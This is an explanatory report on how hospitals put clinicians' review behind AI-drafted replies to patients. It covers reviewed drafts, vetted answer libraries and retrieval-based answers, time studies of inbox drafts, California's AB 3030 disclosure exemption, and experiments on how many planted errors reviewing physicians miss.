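# Expert-reviewed AI answers to patients' questions: what review costs and when vetted answers can be reused

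## Three ways to put a clinician's judgement behind an AI answer

Hospitals, clinics and public health programmes answer many written questions from patients through web portals, messaging apps and texts. In recent years, some have begun to use large language models, AI programs trained on vast amounts of text, to write the replies. These replies are fluent and usually right, but patients can seldom tell when one is wrong, so health services look for ways to apply a clinician's judgement to them. A clinician can check each new answer, or approve an answer once so that the service can send the same text to everyone who asks that question. Alternatively, clinicians can approve a set of documents and let a model write its own answers from them.

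The differences show up even with a simple question. A patient is due at eight in the morning for a gastroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the mouth into the stomach. The evening before, she writes to ask whether she may drink water. Sato, Matsushita and colleagues (2025) use this question in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* to show the possible consequences of an AI error. If a model generates an unfounded "yes", the hospital may have to cancel the procedure, or the patient may come to harm.

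Whether "yes" is wrong depends on the hospital. Under St George's Hospital's *Gastroscopy/OGD* (2026), a leaflet for patients in London, she may eat until six hours before the appointment and drink clear fluids until two hours before. "Yes" is therefore correct there for the evening, provided the answer includes the two-hour limit. Guy's and St Thomas', in *Preparing for a gastroscopy*, permits only small sips of water during the last six hours and none in the last two. Under NHS Golden Jubilee's *Gastroscopy Instructions*, patients at the Scottish hospital with a morning appointment may eat and drink normally until midnight, then take sips of clear water until six. A full glass at three in the morning would be fine at St George's but against the rules at the other two. An over-cautious "no" can also cause needless discomfort. In a 2026 randomised trial with older patients, *Impact of reducing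 the duration of fasting and no drinking*, a cup of liquid food four hours before the gastroscopy and a glass of water two hours before made patients significantly more comfortable, with no significant rise in complications.

### A clinician reads every draft

The most direct method is the reviewed draft, in which a model writes a reply to the patient's message and a nurse or doctor reads it, edits it if necessary and sends it. Some services send the answer first and have a clinician read it soon after. The patient then hears sooner, but may act on a mistake before the correction arrives. The clinician judges one answer for one patient, and can check the patient's record first. The service has to pay for a separate review of every answer. If a thousand patients a year ask about water, clinicians read a thousand drafts, most of them nearly identical.

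Handling time is the time a clinician spends working on one answer, and it determines what the check costs in wages. Waiting time is the time between the patient's question and the checked answer. A nurse might need only thirty seconds to check the draft about water but not open it until nine the next morning, an hour after the appointment. The quality of a review also depends on how carefully the clinician reads the draft. People who work with a machine's suggestions tend to accept them without checking them fully, which researchers call automation bias, and a clinician reading the nine-hundredth draft about water is clearly at risk of it.

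The idea of having AI draft the answers dates from the first months of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) started from the growing workload of answering patients. Electronic messages from patients rose 1.6-fold with the COVID-19 pandemic, and each one added 2.3 minutes of work in the record system. US privacy rules kept the researchers from giving real patients' messages to the chatbot, so they took 195 questions that physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. They pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session running GPT-3.5, then showed the physician's and ChatGPT's answers, unlabelled and in random order, to three health professionals from a team of five.

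In 78.6% of the 585 ratings, the professional preferred the chatbot's answer. The team rated the quality of 78.5% of the chatbot's answers as good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians'. For empathy, the figures were 45.1% and 4.6%. Length explains part of the gap. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and when Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%. The physicians were also volunteers writing to strangers on a public forum, and a patient's own doctor writes differently.

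The study's raters were also its co-authors, and they did not score accuracy separately, which matters a good deal if a check is meant to catch errors. One chatbot reply, to a person who had swallowed a toothpick, warned that a toothpick can puncture the digestive tract, then advised that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed. All three raters preferred this reply to the physician's answer.

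Most importantly, the study compared finished answers. Nobody in it edited a draft and sent it to a patient, so it has no figures on how long editing takes or which errors an editor catches. Ayers and colleagues proposed trying AI drafts that clinicians edit next, and called for randomised trials. Hospitals have since tried such drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that their clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

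The 2022 model has long been superseded, and OpenAI has scheduled the last GPT-3.5 versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, doctors in September 2024 could still improve older models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, the unedited answers of two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored higher than physicians' answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. If the average draft is already better than what the clinician would have written, review is useful mainly for catching the rare bad draft, which the clinician has to find among hundreds of good ones.

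### A clinician approves the answer once

The thousand patients who ask about water could also all get the same text. A vetted answer is one that a clinician has approved in advance and that the service stores for use with more than one patient. These answers form an answer library, often organized as frequently asked questions (FAQ). Software compares each incoming message with the stored questions and returns the answer to the closest match. Sending that answer word for word, with nothing added by a model, is called verbatim reuse. Sato and colleagues built their Japanese system, LENOHA, on this principle, using AI to match questions but not to write clinical content.

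The clinician checks the wording before any patient asks, so patients wait almost no time for an answer at any hour. The service pays for the initial check once, then for upkeep, which means approving answers again as medicine changes. For example, St George's Hospital published its leaflet in January 2026 and set the next review for December 2028.

No clinician checks whether the stored answer fits the new message. Suppose the patient asks whether she may take her omeprazole, a drug against stomach acid, with a glass of water tonight. Software that gives too much weight to "glass of water" and "tonight" returns the stored answer that she may drink water until two hours before the gastroscopy. This is a false match, a stored answer returned for a question it does not fit. The answer about water is correct, but the patient will read it as permission to take the tablet, and St George's tells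 people having their first gastroscopy to stop omeprazole two weeks ahead.

A correct match can fail the patient too. A generic answer is one that a clinician or model has written to hold for every patient who asks a given question. A tailored answer is for one patient's question, condition or record. "Clear fluids until two hours before, no food for six hours" is generic, and for most people it works. It does not hold for people on GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic, Wegovy and Mounjaro, which treat diabetes and obesity and slow the emptying of the stomach. St George's Hospital tells these patients to eat nothing for 24 hours. A tailored answer for one of them would be: yes, you may drink water and other clear fluids until two hours before your appointment, but eat nothing more until after the test. (If she has just had dinner, the hospital would rather know tonight than in the morning.)

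*Holding vs Continuing GLP-1/GIP Agonists Before Upper Endoscopy* (Ahmad, Garg and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this exception. The randomised trial, at two Cleveland Clinic centres, covered 60 adults who took these drugs and were about to have an upper endoscopy, the family of examinations that includes gastroscopy. One group continued the drug and the other skipped a dose; both followed the usual fasting instructions. Among patients who had only the upper endoscopy, the stomach was too full to examine properly in 7 of the 15 who continued and 1 of the 20 who skipped a dose. The groups are small because the trial stopped early, after a planned halfway analysis found a large enough difference. Nobody inhaled stomach contents or needed a hospital bed, so the harm was a failed examination. None of the eight patients with overly full stomachs had stomach symptoms that day, so a service can't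 rely on such patients to report a problem and has to ask about the drug or check the record.

One way to repair a generic answer and still reuse it is to write the exceptions into it. St George's does this with omeprazole, telling first-time patients to stop the drug but patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, not to. This makes the text longer and leaves patients to recognise their own case. Another way is to store separate answers, such as one for people on GLP-1 drugs and one for people with diabetes. Each added answer then needs its own approval and is one more near-identical entry that the matching software could confuse with the others.

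### A model writes from approved documents

A model can also draw on clinicians' work while writing a new answer for each patient, if the service gives it the hospital's own instructions. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a chosen set of documents and a model uses them to write an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique under that name, for general knowledge, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their software did the same with each question, fetched the five or ten passages with the closest numbers, and passed them with the question to a language model, which wrote the answer. Replacing the documents updates the answers without retraining the model.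 The chatbot in *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* follows the same steps, using medical reference documents instead of Wikipedia.

For the question about water, such a system at St George's would fetch the paragraph on fasting, and also the one on GLP-1 drugs if the patient had mentioned Ozempic. It would then write two or three sentences that fit her case. Clinicians check the documents in advance and can test a sample of answers before launch, but no clinician reads her answer before she does. Most of the work comes at the start, and each further question takes almost none of a clinician's time.

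However, the model can give answers that aren't in the approved documents. On one test set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the fetched passages contained the right answer. This is useful for trivia, but in a hospital it means the model can fall back on what it learned elsewhere, which may include another hospital's fasting rule.

Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, measured how often answers of this kind go wrong. They gave several models the complete instructions that Ohio State University's medical centre hands to patients before a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and used models to simulate the patients. Medical raters found 216 of 231 replies from o3 correct (93.5%), the best result among the models judged.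 But 11 of o3's 17 errors were harmful, meaning that a patient who followed the advice could have had the procedure cancelled or broken a fasting or medication rule. Leaving out the two-hour limit on liquids was a common harmful error across the models, and is the same mistake as the earlier "yes" without its time limit. Every request included the full instructions, so a failure to retrieve the relevant rule cannot explain these errors. Stronger models have appeared since, and real patients may phrase things less clearly than simulated ones, so the study's error rate cannot be applied directly to a hospital today.

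Kaumenova and colleagues also had a second model screen the replies and replace doubtful ones with advice to contact the clinic. This filter removed only one of o3's harmful errors. Advice to contact the clinic is a form of escalation, which means passing a question to a human or telling the patient to seek care in person. Every service needs escalation, however it produces its ordinary answers. If a patient writes after her gastroscopy that she has black, tarry stools, St George's tells her to call the endoscopy unit or, outside working hours, to go to an emergency department or phone for advice. She should not be left waiting for someone to review a draft, or be sent a stored answer about diet. Recall is the share of such messages that a system catches, so one that flags 19 out of 20 has a recall of 95%. Recall does not count false alarms, so a system that sends every message to a nurse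 has a recall of 100% even though it saves no work.

Services can combine these methods. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients asked ChatGPT questions during consent talks before an operation, under a doctor's supervision. Replies averaged 91 words with retrieval from documents and 283 words without it, so retrieval left the doctor about a third as much text to check. Services can also add a draft that a clinician has corrected for one patient to the answer library for the next patient.

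Which arrangement makes sense depends on how much clinician time a check takes, how long patients wait for it, and how many errors it misses. It depends just as much on how often a reused answer was written for a different question, or fits the question but not the patient who asked it.

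## AI drafts in hospital inboxes, where a clinician checks every reply

Hospitals in the United States began trying out reviewed drafts within months of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, announced a pilot in which a model drafted replies to patients' messages. Many US health systems have since introduced the feature widely, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. The drafts appear inside the record system, which time-stamps clinicians' actions, so researchers can see how long clinicians spent reading a message, whether they started from the draft, and how long they took to write their reply.

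### From the patient's message to the reply

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe the steps at a large Dutch university hospital that uses Epic's software. A patient writes through the portal, and GPT-3.5 Turbo sorts the message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications and paperwork. For each category the hospital has prepared a prompt, which is a set of written instructions for the model. The software adds the patient's message and extracts from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and coming appointments, and sends all of it to GPT-4, which writes a draft. The hospital's team tried each version of a prompt on at least 20 old messages and went through three to six versions. (Early on, the model rendered "hearing loss" in Dutch as "no ears".)

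The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply. To use the draft, the clinician has to open it as a reply, since no button sends it straight to the patient. The clinician can then edit any or all of it, or send it unchanged.

At UC San Diego Health in California, one of the first hospitals to use the feature, the draft usually appears within a minute of the patient's message. If it takes more than four minutes, the physician gets the message without a draft. The patient still has to wait for a physician to open the inbox, which may take hours, so drafts can shorten the wait only if they help physicians get through their messages faster.

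*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows some of San Diego's drafts next to the replies physicians sent. One patient wrote that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The draft said it was good that the knee was better and raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and that an examination should come first. Another draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose that the pharmacy had. The physician was worried that the dose was high and that the patient could not split it, and asked what the patient thought. In both cases the physician kept the pleasantries and rewrote most of the medical advice.

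### What happened to reading and writing time

The San Diego study also has the strongest design of the live studies, because Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly chose which physicians got the drafts first. Of the 52 primary care physicians who volunteered, 25 got drafts immediately and 27 got them three weeks later. Seventy colleagues who had not volunteered served as a further comparison group. The team timed 10,679 replies over nine weeks. Reading time ran from opening the message to clicking a reply button, so it included any time spent looking at the draft. Writing time ran from that click until the physician sent the reply.

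With drafts available, reading time rose by an estimated 21.8% and replies grew 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. The changes in time were small in seconds. Among the physicians who started immediately, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31, and median writing time fell from 70 seconds to between 60 and 65.

These figures cover every reply by a physician who had the feature, whether or not the physician used the draft, so they are a fair measure of the feature's effect on an inbox. They are still imprecise, because reading time could plausibly have risen by anywhere from 5% to 41%, and writing time could have fallen by as much as 17%. The team designed the study to detect a 20% saving, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The second group's median reading time had also risen from 25 to 29 seconds before that group had any drafts. The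 statistical model corrects for trends that all the groups shared, but a change specific to that group could still distort the estimate.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also found no time saving in a Stanford pilot that gave drafts to 162 clinicians in primary care and in gastroenterology and hepatology. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change from before the pilot.

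In the Dutch study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, 100 clinicians from 14 specialties sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024, and they started from the draft in 58% of them. The drafts were less useful than that share suggests. In more than half of the replies that began as drafts, less than 10% of the words matched the draft. Only 227 of the 919 replies, about a quarter, shared more of their wording with a draft.

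| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Started from the draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Started from the draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

The times are medians, so reading and writing do not add up to the total. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank reply, but 19 seconds more before they began writing. Their total times, 153 and 157 seconds respectively, were not meaningfully different. Replies in the middle row took longest, although some of those clinicians may have clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it.

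Patients got longer replies for the same amount of clinician time, with a median of 54 words instead of 34, but the study didn't measure whether they wanted them. Clinicians also chose case by case when to use a draft, so the differences between rows may partly reflect different kinds of message. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and gastroenterologists in 30%, although the prompts were the same for every specialty.

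The largest of these studies, at New York University's hospitals, did find that replies based on drafts were faster. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the study followed more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When clinicians and support staff saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time. Those replies took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch.

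### Unused drafts cost time too

The saving of 24 seconds per reply applies only to the drafts that staff use. If 100 messages arrive with drafts, then at New York's rates staff start from about 19 of the drafts and save a little under eight minutes in all. They answer the other 81 messages without the draft, but most of them will have looked at it before deciding. If each look takes six seconds, that cancels the saving. The typical Dutch draft was about 50 words long, which takes perhaps 12 seconds to read in full. At that rate, staff would spend about 16 minutes reading drafts they reject, roughly twice the time they save.

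This calculation is rough because it treats medians as averages. It may also overstate the time the drafts save. Staff probably used drafts for messages that were easier to answer anyway, so the drafts probably didn't save all 24 seconds. And if the 355 seconds include a glance at the rejected draft, a reply with no draft on the screen would have taken less time. The New York researchers concluded that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the saving. They suggested that future systems write drafts only for messages where a draft is likely to help.

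The work that unused drafts create depends on how many of them clinicians see. *Poetic or Prosaic?* covers 30 primary care physicians at a large academic health system from September 2023 to August 2024. The software generated 66,200 drafts and showed 21,073, and the physicians used 2,264, or 11% of those they saw. At six seconds each, the roughly 18,800 rejected drafts would have taken the group about 31 hours, while the used drafts would have saved 15 hours at 24 seconds each. The net loss would be only about half an hour per physician over the study period.

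Other pilots had similar rates of use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists two. In one, 119 nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other clinicians used 12% of their drafts. In the other, physicians used 17.5%, and the rate reached 35.8% in a later period, after nurses had joined. Only 2.6% of the second pilot's drafts went out with little or no editing.

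Many clinicians still like the feature. At Stanford, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell during the pilot, even though the time measurements showed no change. The physicians in *Poetic or Prosaic?* reported that drafts saved them time, but they used them less and less. One San Diego physician valued the empathetic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it". Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, which would help a hospital that is losing staff to burnout. The evidence for this is weaker than the timing data, though. Only 73 of Stanford's 162 clinicians appear in the survey results, and the comparison was with their own scores before the pilot, so anything else that changed in those weeks could have affected the answers.

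US hospitals mostly bear the cost of these replies themselves. The federal agency that runs Medicare has billing codes for portal messages, but Guo and colleagues explain that the codes require medical decision-making and more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days. A typical San Diego reply takes about a minute and a half of reading and writing, well short of the required time.

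### Why clinicians discard drafts

If clinicians rejected drafts only because they contained mistakes, better models would solve the problem. Research at Dartmouth points to a different difficulty, which is that clinicians answer the same message in very different ways. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, built a measure of how far a draft is from the reply that a particular clinician wrote. A model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Every sentence with a match is one the clinician would not have to write. Sentences without a match count as additions, and whatever remains of the draft counts as deletions. With M matches, A additions and D deletions, the score is

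2M / (2M + A + D).

Suppose the AI draft has eight sentences and the clinician's own reply has four, two of which the draft covers. The clinician would have to delete six sentences from the draft and add two, so the score is 4/12, or 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 33% reduction in editing work.

The best commercial model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what a good reply contains, scored 0.26. A much smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, trained on clinicians' earlier replies, scored 0.25. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. By this measure, the best drafts were already as close to what a clinician would write as a colleague's reply would be.

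Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. A score of 0.26 means editing about 74%, and a colleague's reply would need 76% edited. A model could therefore match an excellent doctor and still miss Burdick's target unless it also learned the habits of the doctor signing the message. Seegmiller and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend adapting models to individual clinicians.

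The measure is probably too strict, however, because it assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it matches what they would have written without it. In practice people accept a sentence that is good enough, and deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one. The study did not time anyone editing a draft. Dartmouth mentions 146,000 conversations from the hospital's portal, but the researchers used almost all of them for training. They scored the models on 700 messages, and tested the commercial ones only on 100 partly artificial messages to protect patients' privacy. The hospital did not allow the models to answer live messages.

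Small models without special instructions or training rarely asked about symptoms (2% of drafts) or medication (5%), whereas clinicians did so in 36% and 30% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Part of this gap comes from the method, since many of the clinicians wrote their replies on a form with a separate box for each kind of content, including questions. But an example in Dartmouth's article fits the pattern. A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft attributed the nausea to the drug and said she might need to adjust her diet. The physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant.

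Editing could not have fixed that draft, because it answered a question that the physician wasn't ready to answer. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of drafts in primary care, found the same weakness. Among 139 general cases, it found problems with gathering information in 37% and with the information given to the patient in 40%. The model in that study had access to the patient's medications but not the notes from clinic visits. Instructions help to some extent. In the Dartmouth tests, telling the small models what kinds of content a reply might need raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms from 2% to 26%.

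Hospitals and vendors also make drafts vaguer on purpose. In Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues' *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), an earlier study at New York University, 16 primary care physicians rated the information in the drafts about as highly as that in staff replies, but more often found the drafts unhelpful or irrelevant. The researchers suspected this was because of guardrails, instructions that keep the model from giving medical information too confidently. These are meant to prevent invented facts and stop clinicians from relying too much on the draft. A draft that advises the patient to make an appointment is unlikely to be dangerous but saves the physician very little work.

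### Drafts that know more about the patient

The live pilots described here ran in 2023 and 2024, mostly on GPT-4, with short extracts from the chart. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the Mayo Clinic, compares Epic's own drafts with drafts from a system built by the hospital that can search the record. It uses 51 messages from early 2026 that patients had sent to the radiation oncology department, each with one draft from Epic and two from the hospital's system. In the hospital's system, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches the general record and the department's database for relevant facts. A second model, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses those facts to write the reply.

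Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing where they came from, and could consult the patients' records as they would at work. On a five-point scale for overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, the GPT-4.1 drafts 4.27 and the Gemini drafts 4.39. The clinicians judged that about 70% of the hospital's own drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Some complained that Epic's drafts offered reassurance and general information without answering the question. The hospital's system more often used facts from the record and explained things directly.

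The errors were also specific to the patient. One Gemini draft mentioned a medication that was not in the patient's chart. Another wrongly told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer. In one prostate cancer case, all the systems, including Epic's, recommended repeating the PSA test every six months, an ordinary interval but inappropriate for this patient. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so readers cannot tell from the study how often they occur or which system makes more of them. The systems differed less in correctness than in completeness and empathy, and the clinicians agreed least about correctness.

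These drafts change the reviewer's job. A physician can dismiss a vague draft at a glance, but has to open the chart to check one that says "continue your medication as before", because that advice is useful only if the patient takes the medication. Cao and colleagues also note that less editing need not mean less work, since someone still has to verify laboratory values, drugs and treatment details. They measured perceived effort, not minutes. The risk of automation bias also grows when seven drafts in ten need no changes.

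The ratings may be somewhat generous. The researchers left out simple administrative requests, messages that depended on earlier correspondence and questions that required live access to hospital systems, so the sample suits a model that reasons from the record. Because the drafts were written after the fact, the models could also sometimes use information added to the record after the patient wrote. An oncologist confirmed that this happened in one draft, but removing that message and another suspect one barely changed the scores. The gap between the systems is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, though the study can't separate the effect of fuller records from that of different models and looser instructions.

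### California's exemption for reviewed messages

In California, hospitals also have a legal reason to have clinicians review AI drafts. Assembly Bill 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The hospital may leave out both if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law took effect on January 1, 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025), and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the notice requirement as existing law in August 2026.

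The exemption for reviewed messages was one of the amendments that the Medical Board of California (2024) summarised shortly before the bill passed. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians.

A hospital can thus comply by labelling the message or by paying someone qualified to read it. The label is cheap to add but may reduce patients' goodwill. In a survey experiment included in Hu and colleagues' review, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee preferred lightly edited AI replies to physicians' own, but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI had been involved. In 2023, before the law existed, San Diego's replies carried a default line saying that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. AB 3030 would let the hospital drop that line because a physician reviews the replies.

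The law therefore gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician between the model and the patient, even when the drafts save no time, but much less reason to ensure the review is good. The exemption requires a provider to have read and reviewed the message, but sets no minimum time and no duty to check the chart. The hospital can omit the notice whether a physician skims a draft for three seconds or looks up every drug in it. If the skimmed draft contains an error, the patient has less warning than someone who gets the same text from a labelled chatbot.

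The rule is harder to apply when the review happens at another time. A service that sends the AI's answer and has a nurse read it an hour later would presumably need the notice, because nobody has reviewed the message when the patient receives it. It is less clear whether an AI-written answer from a library needs the notice, because a clinician has approved the text but has never seen the question it is being used to answer.

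## Experiments on the errors reviewers let through

California's exemption assumes that a clinician who reads a draft will notice what is wrong with it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization rely on the same assumption. All three recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to a 2026 analysis in BMJ Future Health that calls the assumption fragile. It is hard to test in a live inbox, because a reply with a missed error looks the same as a correct one in the hospital's logs. The most direct tests therefore use invented patients.

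### Oncologists edit GPT-4's drafts

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) report a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a short medical history and a question for the doctor, and an oncologist corrected the cases until they were realistic. In the first stage, six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages from scratch. In the second, each edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 other messages into replies they would send. They did not know who or what had written the drafts, and they rated each one after editing it.

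In 91 of the 156 ratings (58%), the oncologist considered the draft acceptable as written. In 11 (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. The medical facts in GPT-4's drafts were mostly right. When a draft was faulty, it usually misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to make the urgency clear to the patient.

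These rates come from a 2023 model and are a poor guide to the drafts a hospital would get today. The drafts' effect on what doctors write may persist with newer models. Doctors' replies from scratch averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as education, self-care and instructions to come in. The mix in the edited replies was nearly the same as in the drafts and clearly different from that in the replies doctors wrote themselves. When two doctors answered the same message from scratch, they barely agreed on what to include (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With drafts, the kappa rose to 0.52.

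Chen and colleagues suspect automation bias, meaning that doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Part of the effect may be harmless, because a doctor who writes 34 words leaves out useful advice for lack of time, and it's reasonable to keep that advice when a model supplies it. But this doesn't explain why the doctors' own replies more often told the patient to come in, or said what the doctor would do next. The 2023 preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, reports that edited replies also recommended urgent evaluation less often, although this difference was statistically significant in only one of two sets of replies.

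The doctors changed a draft more when they thought it harmful and less when they thought a human had written it. They believed a human was the writer in 31% of cases. The 7.1% includes only dangers that the doctors noticed. A doctor who overlooked an error would have rated the draft as safe, so the study can't show how many errors got through. Researchers can count those only if they know where the errors are.

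### Planted errors in primary care

A team at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area, planted the errors itself and published the results in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. As Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe it, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts as they saw fit. Four drafts were faulty:

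- One had a typing error in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One understated the urgency of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one caught all four. At least 13 missed each error, and only five picked up the ketoacidosis. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

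Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine of the 20, sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been checked. This weakens a proposal in Chen and colleagues' preprint to monitor reviewers by measuring how much they change.

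The experiment was small, with 20 physicians and four errors, and a different choice of errors could have changed the average a lot. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which gave the physicians more reason to be suspicious than drafts from a good model would. All 20 worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing alone.

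### Other tests of wrong advice

No one seems to have repeated the simulation with patient messages. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) mentions automation bias among ophthalmologists who edited drafts, but the closest later test with planted errors concerns diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in scores was probably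 larger among those who read the faulty advice.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

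Pathologists did far better in a 2026 trial of a real system, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its mistake in only 12 readings. Another live trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of physicians who worked without the chatbot. The physicians in this trial could form their own view during a consultation, whereas a doctor answering a portal message may have little besides the message and the chart.

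The radiologists and the pathologists could all see the image, yet one group often followed wrong advice and the other seldom did. How many errors reviewers catch evidently depends heavily on the task and on the errors, so a hospital can't assume that a figure from another study applies to its own reviewers.

### How many errors remain after review

Suppose a fraction *e* of drafts is faulty and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the faulty ones. They miss the rest, so the share of replies that still carry an error is

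e(1 − c).

Suppose an older model writes 1,000 drafts, 60 of them faulty. Reviewers who catch a third of the errors, as at MedStar, correct 20 drafts and send 40 faulty replies. The hospital then switches to a model that produces only 10 faulty drafts per thousand. The reviewers become less careful and catch one of the ten. Nine faulty replies now go out instead of 40, even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching errors.

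To find how far vigilance must fall to cancel the gain, set the old and new shares equal. If the new model's error rate is *e′*, the break-even catch rate is

c′ = 1 − (e/e′)(1 − c).

In the example this gives 1 − 6 × 2/3 = −3. A catch rate can't be negative, so no loss of vigilance can cancel the gain. If the reviewers stopped reading altogether, 10 faulty replies would go out, far fewer than 40. When reviewers catch only a third of errors, any new model that makes at least a third fewer errors leaves patients no worse off by this count, even if the reviewers then catch none.

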